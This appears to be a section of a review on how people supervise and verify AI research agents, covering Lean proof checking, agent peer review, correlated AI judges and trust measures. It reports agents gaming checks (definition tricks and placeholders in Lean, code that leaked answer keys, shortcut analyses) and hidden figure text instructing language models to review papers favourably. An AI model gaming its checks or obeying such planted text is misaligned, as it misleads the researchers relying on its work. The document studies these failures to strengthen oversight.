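### Reviewing only the outcome

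Leaving the agent alone and checking what it delivers takes the least effort during the run. The pharmacologist can rerun the code on the original records and check twenty patients by hand. She can add a known age effect to a copy of the data and see whether the code finds it. She can also shuffle the patients' ages at random, after which any age effect should disappear. These tests would catch many coding errors, and she should run them however closely she has supervised the agent.

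Checking an agent's final answer does not necessarily reveal a bad method. In another task at the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare the speed of a group of flies with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when it looked at how the agent had worked.

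Outcome review is more reliable when a complete test exists, as with a proof that a computer can check line by line. The drug study has no such test. If the agent chose its definition of dizziness after trying twelve, the code will still run without errors and reproduce the reported number, so rerunning it won't reveal how the agent chose the definition.

### When the experiment is physical

A physical experiment can destroy the thing it measures, whereas a mistake in the drug analysis wastes computing time but leaves the patient records intact. *PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs an instrument at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The instrument fires ions at a material and analyzes the particles that come off, which uses up that spot on the sample. The right settings depend on the sample and can drift during a session, so a fixed script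 can run all night and produce nothing usable.

Two human reviews come before the run. At the first, the researcher decides whether the planned measurements would answer the scientific question. The agent then turns the plan into a program, and at the second review the researcher checks whether it is safe to run, starting with the safety limits. After each measurement the agent has four choices:

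- accept the measurement and move on
- correct a setting by a formula fixed in advance, and measure again at a spare spot
- repeat the measurement once at a spare spot with the same settings
- stop and wait for the researcher.

All the agent's commands to the instrument go through a separate program that enforces limits, and the hardware has its own safety cut-outs. The agent may end a run by itself only if the operator has allowed it to for that run.

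In a test on thin films of tungsten oxide, the agent made 35 measurements in 8.1 hours and corrected its settings three times. It also diagnosed a disturbance in the ion source that nobody had programmed it to expect. The work took less than two hours of the researcher's attention. The team had hidden the films' compositions from the agent, and all four tested predictions held up when the team revealed the compositions. One study of one series of films is weak evidence of how often the agent would accept a bad measurement.

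Pausing the agent can ruin some experiments. If a researcher heats a sample and measures it at fixed intervals to see how fast atoms spread, a delay between measurements changes the experiment. For such experiments, Ievlev and colleagues put the checkpoint after the whole series of measurements. If the pharmacologist's agent also tested stored blood, she would have to keep back part of each sample for a second attempt and decide beforehand which steps nobody may interrupt.

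### What scientists want to check

How closely to supervise also depends on what researchers are willing to hand over. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, reports on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2 is a research institute that builds open AI models and scientific tools. It grouped the scientists' concerns into five dimensions of trust, which translate easily to the drug study:

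- Validation: can the pharmacologist check the answer and the method behind it?
- Privacy: did the patient data stay where it should?
- Objectivity: did the agent look for studies that contradict its hypothesis?
- Accountability: who checks the finding and stands behind it?
- Transparency: can she see how the agent reached its answer?

Many of the scientists wanted to delegate time-consuming work such as processing large data sets, writing code, documenting experimental procedures and doing repetitive administrative tasks. They disagreed about other tasks. One biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026). Some feared they would learn less if an agent did the work.

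Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) describes an event where Hoifung Poon of the biotechnology company Recursion made a similar distinction. Searching records and structuring information are tedious but fairly easy to verify. A suggestion for an unexpected experiment may be more valuable, but judging it often takes further analysis and replication.

Seventeen interviews can show that a concern exists, but not how common it is. All the scientists worked in the United States and came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. Ai2 calls the study exploratory and says it does not represent scientific opinion or test any particular agent. Some answers were about agents more autonomous than any the scientists had used, and people may supervise less carefully in practice than they say they would.

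### How often people step in

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the previous six months. The hours are estimates of how long a person would take, and an agent may finish much sooner. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described them as agent time. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. The company says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

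The figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how many failed tasks a timely intervention could have saved. It also doesn't distinguish between corrections that rescued a task and interventions made because the researcher had a change of mind. Tasks without an intervention are just as hard to interpret, because the agent may have needed no help or nobody may have been watching.

The second possibility becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If its researchers had done nothing but watch agents, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Use also varied widely among researchers. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of model time a day, while the top tenth used more than $7,000.

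### Can one person supervise many agents?

Passi and Singh argue that supervision under these conditions easily becomes supervision in name only. A person can intervene usefully only if she understands what the system can do, can see what it is doing and has real control over it. Developers tend to add approval prompts and pause buttons because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work, but a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. More reliable agents can be harder to supervise, because people stop expecting mistakes. When a mistake does get through, the supervisor takes the blame for a failure she had little chance of preventing.

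The volume of material makes supervision harder. In one case that Passi and Singh cite, researchers asked a group of five agents which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read. Some AI safety researchers who run only a handful of agents say they already fail to notice when an agent games its task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets past the supervisors.

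In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a team tested agents on benchmark tasks and examined the results afterwards. The cases show convincingly how a good answer can conceal a bad method, but they don't measure how often supervision fails in ordinary research. The argument also applies most strongly to a person who tries to follow everything the agent does, and there are at least three ways to avoid doing so.

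One approach is to build better tools for supervisors. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a set of linked charts for supervising a large collection of agent-written papers. Pal and Mueller tried it on the output of FARS, a research system that wrote more than 166 papers in just over 417 hours, about one every two and a half hours. A supervisor starts with the spread of review scores, looks at which criticisms recur and whether they fade over time, and then uses a plot of novelty against review score to choose which papers to read.

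Among the first 103 papers, about three quarters scored between 5 and 6, which the tool labels acceptable. The AI reviewer criticized lower-scoring papers more often for weak comparisons, missing related work and inadequate statistics, but it also assigned the scores, so the two should be expected to agree. The tool measures novelty by how rare a paper's keywords are within the collection, so a paper on a well-studied topic can look novel if FARS hadn't written about it before. The tool uses the papers and reviews but not the agents' logs. Pal and Mueller have not yet had experts formally evaluate it, and they say that it should not replace expert review. The charts may help a supervisor decide what to read first, but a high score is not a good reason to skip a paper.

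A clearer display of a single agent's work can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a new interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. Tools that support a specific test may be more effective. The plot of the fly's legs worked because the researcher knew what a correct analysis had to look like. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. With that feature, the pharmacologist could go straight from a patient count to the script that dropped 8,600 people.

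Another way is to run fewer agents, or agents that need less checking. The run at Oak Ridge took almost two hours of a researcher's attention, so one person could supervise about four such runs in a working day, provided that they didn't all need her at once. Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, which is about a quarter less.

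The third is to give agents narrower tasks, and many organizations already do. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The pharmacologist could use one agent to find papers, another to draft the plan and a third to run it, with a separate test for each. She would spend more time passing work between them and would still have to make sure all three were answering the same question.

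## Who or what can check the finished result?

Even when a person closely supervises an agent, someone still has to decide whether the finished result is right. Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment with groups of coding agents shows how much there can be to check. The agents ran on one machine, mostly with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, through subscriptions that cost $800 a month. Within a few weeks they had produced material for 45 potential papers in optimization and the physical sciences, and proposals for 8 programs of laboratory experiments in catalysis. Of the 45 papers, 22 were complete drafts, and the rest existed only as notes or as parts of one long summary document.

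Gusev and Bernal Neira allow three working days per item to check that it is correct, new and useful, and to see that any errors get fixed:

(45 + 8) × 3 = 159 working days

At an assumed three days per item, the review would take one person more than seven months. The researchers think three days is too few for a careful check of a full draft. Even at one day per item, the review would take more than ten weeks.

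A finished result can be checked at three levels. Mechanical checks are tests that a computer can settle, such as running a proof checker or repeating a computation. In agent review, a different AI system, or a fresh copy of the same system with no memory of the work, assesses the result. In human review, people assess the same questions. Mechanical checks are the most reliable of the three, but they cover the narrowest questions.

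### What a proof checker settles

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a readable paper. According to Torres (2026, The Hallway Track newsletter, *No. 035*), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading a hundred pages a day would need almost seven years to read that much.

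Lean's users certified the proof the next day. They worked through four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had written eight days before the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers:

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Yes. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of checked mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
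2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

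The extra checkers matter because Lean is itself a program and can have bugs, including one discovered in 2026 that affected the soundness of its checking. Two of the other checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The checkers also worked on an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original files contained malicious code.

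Two mathematicians published detailed checks of their own. On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out hidden assumptions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result the next day from all 175,187 files. Both ran their checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic agent helped to check an Anthropic result. The verdict came from the proof checkers, though, and relying on the agent for it would have been a serious weakness. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the work.

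A proof in ordinary prose gets no such verdict. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil posted a human-written proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models had pointed out problems in it within hours. Someone then has to decide whether each problem is real and whether Masullo can repair it.

The Lean checks established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Other mathematicians have proposed a public project to extract a version that people can read (Torres 2026, *No. 036*). Gusev and Bernal Neira would call this learning rather than review, since nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is valid. Mathematicians who want to use its ideas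 on other problems will still have to understand it.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because experts had agreed on the formal statement before anyone had a proof. With a new result, the agent that writes the proof often writes the statement too. Lean checks that the statement follows from its assumptions, but it can't check that the statement matches the claim in the paper.

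A proof checker will accept the theorem "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square," which is true because there are no even primes greater than 2. This kind of problem is harder to see in real research. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a formalization in kinetic theory, the study of gases as moving particles, where the proof checker Lean had accepted a theorem about a class of functions. A human reviewer noticed that the class contained only the zero function, so the theorem had almost no content.

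Sometimes the code does not contain the paper's main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Buzzard's finding that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the whole result. The code is still worth having. By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code.

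The mismatch can also be technical. OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 covers methods that use division. Torres points out that the accompanying Lean code covers only methods without division, so only the written argument supports the result for methods that use it.

Agents also take shortcuts. In one group of research agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a trick in a definition rather than a real proof. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that had compiled, because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on, so the placeholder is easy to catch. A trick in a definition doesn't appear in that list, because it changes what the theorem means.

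A person or an agent therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions and compare them with the claim. This is much less work than checking the proof, because statements are usually short, but it requires knowing both the mathematics and Lean. In August, *Palomar* (Tao, 2026) announced a public registry of Lean-verified mathematics, partly because readers who don't use Lean find it hard to tell whether a given collection of code proves what its authors say it does. Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet made this comparison for their agents' Lean proofs when they published them.

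### Rerunning the code

For work done on a computer, the nearest equivalent to a proof checker is running the code again. Reviewers rarely do this because it can take days or weeks. Many published results would not pass such a check. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code for 204 papers in the journal *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26% of them.

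Agents make reruns much easier. One agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. A concern may not be an error, so people would have to follow up on more than forty papers to find out how many were wrong.

Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the reported number, but not whether it does what the paper describes. Nam and colleagues checked ScientistTwo's papers for both by rerunning the code to confirm each reported number and comparing the written method with the program line by line. Automated tools have more trouble with the comparison. In a test, tools given the logs detected nearly all the failed runs that researchers had planted, but they caught fewer mismatches between paper and code.

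The checking program can also be wrong. Some of Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built software that computes lower bounds for optimization problems and writes a certificate for each bound, which a separate program then checks. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by an agent, found that the checker had been accepting steps it should have rejected, an error that rerunning the checker would not have revealed. The repaired checker accepted only 188 of the old certificates. The audit did not show that any of the bounds was false, but 81 of them no longer had a valid proof. A new run produced 203 certificates that passed.

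### When agents review agents

Many questions about a result have no mechanical test. Someone has to judge whether the comparison was fair, whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the result is worth having. Gusev and Bernal Neira required a fresh agent to review every result, and often had one company's model check work done by another company's model. Agents found every error the researchers know of in the collection, including some major ones, before a person had looked at the work. Since nobody independently reviewed the same material, this doesn't show how many errors the agents missed.

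*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint from Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, reports the largest test of agent review so far. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, shared their code and data, and reviewed each other's work. Most of the studies involved training or probing small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

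In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. At first its referees read only the text of each paper. In a test on 16 flawed drafts, they spotted the flaw in 11. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions discussed the limitation. An objection from these referees was therefore weak evidence that the flaw was still there.

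Reviews that involved running or reading the code were much more useful. While the referees were offline, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant.

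An agent working as guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The paper's main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees could tell roughly which criticisms mattered, but an editor who relied on their labels alone would have been wrong about half of the major criticisms and a fifth of the minor ones.

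Agents were weaker at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. Some agents mistook technical faults for discoveries, and once they plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Rerunning the code would not reveal that mistake, because it would produce the same plot.

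Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans but introduced far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigor comes from a blind comparison of 202 agent papers with matched human preprints. The judges were two Gemini models that saw only the text, and the study itself had found text-only AI judges unreliable. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

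The evidence on novelty is better because it includes a direct count. In continual learning, the study of how models learn new things without forgetting old ones, 20% of the agents' 125 studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. Some of the gap is probably because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favor new methods, while the agents' studies had passed no such filter.

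One way to use these findings is to give the reviewing agent the records as well as the paper. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a model from a different family rerun each study from its records before the first agent revised the paper. All five runs ended with a paper whose results another person could recompute. External AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of an academic workshop, but they read only the papers.

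### How nine reviewers can be worth two

Since an agent's review costs so little, it is tempting to order nine. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors. If the nine make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss a given error is

0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002

or about 2 in 100,000. But reviewers that learned from similar data tend to miss the same things. If the nine are worth only two independent reviewers, the chance is

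0.3² = 0.09

or 9%, which is about 4,500 times as high.

The figure of two comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli, who works at Apple, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen. Kohli then measured how strongly the models' errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two models make exactly the same errors. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

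effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.391 even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, or 5.1%. If their errors were independent, this should have happened less than once. Each model was wrong about 32% of the time, so treating the panel as 2.18 independent votes would predict nearly 9%. That estimate is too high here, but it is far closer than the one that assumes independence. Agreement was also a poor sign of correctness, since the models were wrong 9.1% of the time when all nine gave the same answer.

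Using models from different companies, as Gusev and Bernal Neira did, may help less than expected. In Kohli's test, the errors of two models from the same family were only slightly more similar than those of two models from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

This evidence comes from classifying sentences, not reviewing research, and most of the models were several generations old by late 2026. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so an "error" could be a reasonable minority reading, although the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on pairs where people largely agreed. Kohli warns that the overlap may differ for open-ended work such as reviewing code. An editor could test a panel of agents by planting known errors in a set of papers and counting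 the errors that all the agents miss.

The safest way to make checks independent is probably to combine different kinds. A proof checker or a rerun can catch an error that every language model misses. Giving the same model different instructions is less likely to catch such an error.

### Can agents tell good ideas from bad ones?

A reviewer also has to recognize a study that could never have answered its question. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this from a proposal, before there are any results. They extracted 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and labeled each plan sound or unsound according to the scores that human reviewers had given the paper. They then asked twelve models to judge the plans.

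With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound plans and 91.8% of the sound ones. This is a very weak filter, because unsound plans made up 42% of the collection and, at these rates, would still make up about 37% of the approved plans. When instructed to reject anything that was not clearly strong, the models approved only 19.9% of the unsound plans, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. A laboratory using the stricter prompt would reject almost two in three sound plans.

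The models behind the averages differed widely. With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every plan, while Claude Opus 4.6 became a better judge, rejecting 72% of the unsound plans and approving 66% of the sound ones. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better.

The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, so their scores may partly reflect how the experiments turned out. To check for this, Ho and colleagues asked twelve machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, so the labels contain some individual opinion, but opinion alone is unlikely to explain such a high rate.

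Judging which of two sound ideas matters more is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's lead over guessing could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

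Baig and colleagues based the human score only on pairs on which researchers felt strongly and gave clearly different scores. Without this selection, and before discussing their disagreements, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Experts seem to recognize big differences in quality but often disagree about smaller ones, so a model that disagrees with them on an ordinary pair may not be wrong.

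A much larger survey points the same way. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports how 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings agreed with them much more closely, and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. However, the scientists were biased towards ideas that resembled their own and valued likely ideas over new ones, and a model trained on their ratings may well learn these preferences too.

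Whether a result is new is partly a factual question, but agents can answer it only from the literature they find. Torres describes a test by René Bekkers of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, who asked fifteen AI search tools to find 48 known replications of studies on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third of them, and all fifteen together found only half. An agent that finds no earlier work in such a search has not shown that the result is new.

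Authors can also try to manipulate AI reviewers. The same newsletter reports that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden text in the figures of published papers, instructing any language model that read them to give a positive review. A person looking at the figures would not see the text.

### How much do human reviewers catch?

Human review is the usual standard for judging agents, and it is a lower standard than many people assume. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize, researchers inserted errors or weaknesses into a manuscript and sent it to peer reviewers. The reviewers found between a quarter and a third of these flaws, and training the reviewers helped little.

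Extra reviewers help, but not enough. If each finds 30% of the errors independently, three reviewers together will find

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

or about two thirds. The real figure will be lower if some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Reviewers also agree only weakly about the same manuscript, so a paper's fate depends partly on who reads it.

Many peer-reviewed results do not hold up when someone repeats the study. Large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. A failed replication does not prove the reviewers missed an error, because a careful study can still get a false result by chance. But these rates make it hard to argue that a human reviewer's approval settles whether a finding is true.

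Some proofs are too long for anyone to check by reading. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, and could not certify that the proof was correct. A computer-checked version, finished in 2014 after more than a decade of work, confirmed the result.

People still contribute three things that agents do not yet reliably supply, one of which is independence. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models are worth. The estimate is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable. But human reviewers have had different teachers and worked in different laboratories, so it makes sense that their blind spots would overlap less than the models' do.

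Human reviewers can also be held accountable. A reviewer who approves bad work can lose her reputation, and an editor can ask her to explain herself. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that a measured error rate is a better basis for trust than a reputation that nobody checks. That seems right for predicting errors, but someone must still be responsible for acting when an error is found, and they agree that this has to be a person or an institution.

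People are also better so far at judging what is important, though the low agreement in *TASTE* shows that this advantage is smaller and less reliable than experts might think.

### Must a person check everything?

There are obvious reasons to have a person check every result. Agents overclaim, approve weak designs and share blind spots, and someone has to be accountable for what a journal publishes or a hospital uses. Reviewers have always read papers, so it seems reckless to stop when the author is a machine.

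The rule may lead researchers to sign off on results they haven't properly reviewed. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that it was hard to put your name to more work than you understood when a result took months to produce, but a researcher with a swarm of agents can do it easily. If her career depends on how many results she approves, she will be tempted to approve more than she has read, and if she has two weeks to do 159 days of reviewing, she will skim. Outsiders can't tell whether she read a result before approving it.

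One proposal is to hold agents to the standard that human reviewers actually reach. A field should accept agent review if it leaves at most as many serious errors in the final paper as human review does. This is fairer than comparing agents with a perfect reviewer. It would also let each field move a kind of result from human to agent review when the evidence supports it, and back when it does not.

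But equal error rates would not make human and AI review equally safe. Suppose 1,000 papers contain the same faulty statistical step. If different human reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing it, about 300 will object, and the field will soon know about the problem. If one AI model reviews all 1,000 papers and doesn't recognize the fault, it may approve every one. The model could have a better average record than the people because it catches more errors of other kinds. A comparison between agents and people therefore has to record which errors get through and how often the same one recurs, as well as the total.

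Few studies directly compare agents with people at checking research. The trials with planted errors tested people, while the studies of agents used different papers, different faults and often simpler tasks. The most informative experiment would give both groups the same manuscripts, with their code and data. Until a field runs that experiment on its own kind of work, no one can say with much confidence how agents and people compare on it.

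Reviewers can divide a paper into claims. For example, a 40-page draft from Gusev and Bernal Neira's collection might have one theorem proved in Lean, a set of computed bounds and a conclusion about why the bounds matter. Nobody needs to reread the formal proof, but someone should check that the statement proved in Lean matches the theorem in the paper. One agent can recompute the bounds, and another can inspect the program that certifies them. The human reviewer can then spend most of her three days on the assumptions and the conclusion.

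## How is trust in a research agent measured, extended and withdrawn?

Checking a paper claim by claim is slow, and few people will keep it up if the agent is nearly always right. For example, the pharmacologist's agent goes through published trials of blood-pressure drugs and copies out how many patients took each drug and how many reported dizziness. She compares the first few dozen entries with the papers and finds no mistakes. She would now like to check only some of the entries, so she has to decide how many, and what would make her go back to checking them all.

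### Appropriate reliance

A person relies appropriately on an AI system when she accepts its correct output and rejects its incorrect output. Reliance in this sense is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, so someone can distrust an adviser and still decide that following the advice is her best option.

An approval rate can't show whether reliance is appropriate. Suppose that 90 of the agent's next 100 entries are correct, and that two assistants each approve 90 entries. One assistant looks up every paper, approves the 90 correct entries and rejects the 10 wrong ones. The other never opens the papers and rejects 10 entries at random, so on average he approves 81 correct entries and 9 of the 10 wrong ones.

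Separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect output are better, but they can mislead too, because a person may accept correct advice simply because she had already reached the same answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by asking people for their own answer first, then showing them the AI's advice and letting them revise. The measure counts only cases where the two disagreed at first:

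reliance on AI = times she switched to correct advice ÷ times she was wrong and the advice was right

reliance on self = times she kept her correct answer ÷ times she was right and the advice was wrong

If the pharmacologist switched in 18 of 20 cases of the first kind and kept her answer in 4 of 10 cases of the second, she would score 0.9 for taking good advice and 0.4 for resisting bad advice. Other common measures, such as how often people switch to the AI's answer, would not show this difference. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same distinction between how much people rely on AI and whether they should.

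Reviewers of an agent's work rarely produce their own answer first, since that would take as long as doing the job themselves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how to work around this by comparing people who saw the AI's advice with a control group who did not.

People seem to find it hard to reject bad advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time, and 37.7% of the time when the AI also gave an explanation, a difference well within what chance could produce. The explanations did raise the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, apparently because people followed all advice a little more often and most of it was right.

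There is little evidence about how scientists rely on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Having people think a case through before accepting advice helped in some experiments, but showing them the AI's uncertainty had no effect.

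Judging case by case also requires errors to have a pattern that a person can learn to spot. Schemmer and colleagues point out that without one, a person does best by always following whichever is more accurate on average, the AI or herself. The pharmacologist can't tell a miscopied number from a correct one by looking at it. Unless she opens every paper, she has to rely on the agent's average error rate, so she needs to know what work that average covers.

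### What the trust applies to

Two agents can have the same average and deserve different treatment. Imagine that the trials report side effects in five kinds of table. One agent always reads four kinds correctly and always fails on the fifth. Another has an 80% chance of getting any table right, whatever its kind. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose running each task several times and computing

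consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

The first agent scores 1, because its success rate on every task is either 1 or 0. The second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The pharmacologist could leave four kinds of table to the first agent and do the fifth herself, but she would have to keep checking every kind of table the second agent produces.

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The others are robustness to small changes in the instructions or surroundings, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (whether the severity of failures is limited). They tested 15 models released over two years on two sets of general agent tasks. Accuracy improved a good deal over that time, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The tasks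 were not research tasks, and stronger models have since been released, but the result is a good reason not to infer reliability from a high accuracy score.

Trust should therefore apply to a kind of task, done by a particular version of a model, at a stated level of stakes. The version includes the prompt and the tools, since a rephrased instruction or a change in the order of a database's columns may make an agent fail. Stakes matter because the harm from an error depends on how the result is used. A wrong count that wastes an afternoon in the pharmacologist's reading notes could hurt someone if it appeared in a dosing guideline.

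For her agent, the statement might read: this model, with this prompt, may copy patient counts from tables in published trials for internal summaries, with spot checks. It would not allow the agent to judge whether a trial was well designed. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* also recommends deciding task by task, and notes that accuracy is not the only consideration. Schools, for example, still teach children to write by hand, although typing is faster, because handwriting helps them learn.

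### Five levels of autonomy

Trusting an agent with a task leaves open how much it should do on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the role that the user keeps. It follows one request through all five, a report on the use of generative AI in the United States:

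1. Operator: the user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes a document when she clicks a button and completes lines of code.
2. Collaborator: the two share a plan and divide it. The user gives the agent the reading, keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, but asks the user which topics to read more deeply and whether its references are reliable. She can pause it and request changes, but she can't take over.
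4. Approver: the agent chooses the sources, data and analysis. It comes to the user only when it is stuck, for example at a login page, or before an action that needs her consent.
5. Observer: the agent produces the whole report, with code and figures. The user can read its log and switch it off.

The model and its tools are the same at every level, which supports the essay's main claim that autonomy is a design choice developers can make separately from capability. They can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, narrow task. A better model is therefore not in itself a reason to move up a level.

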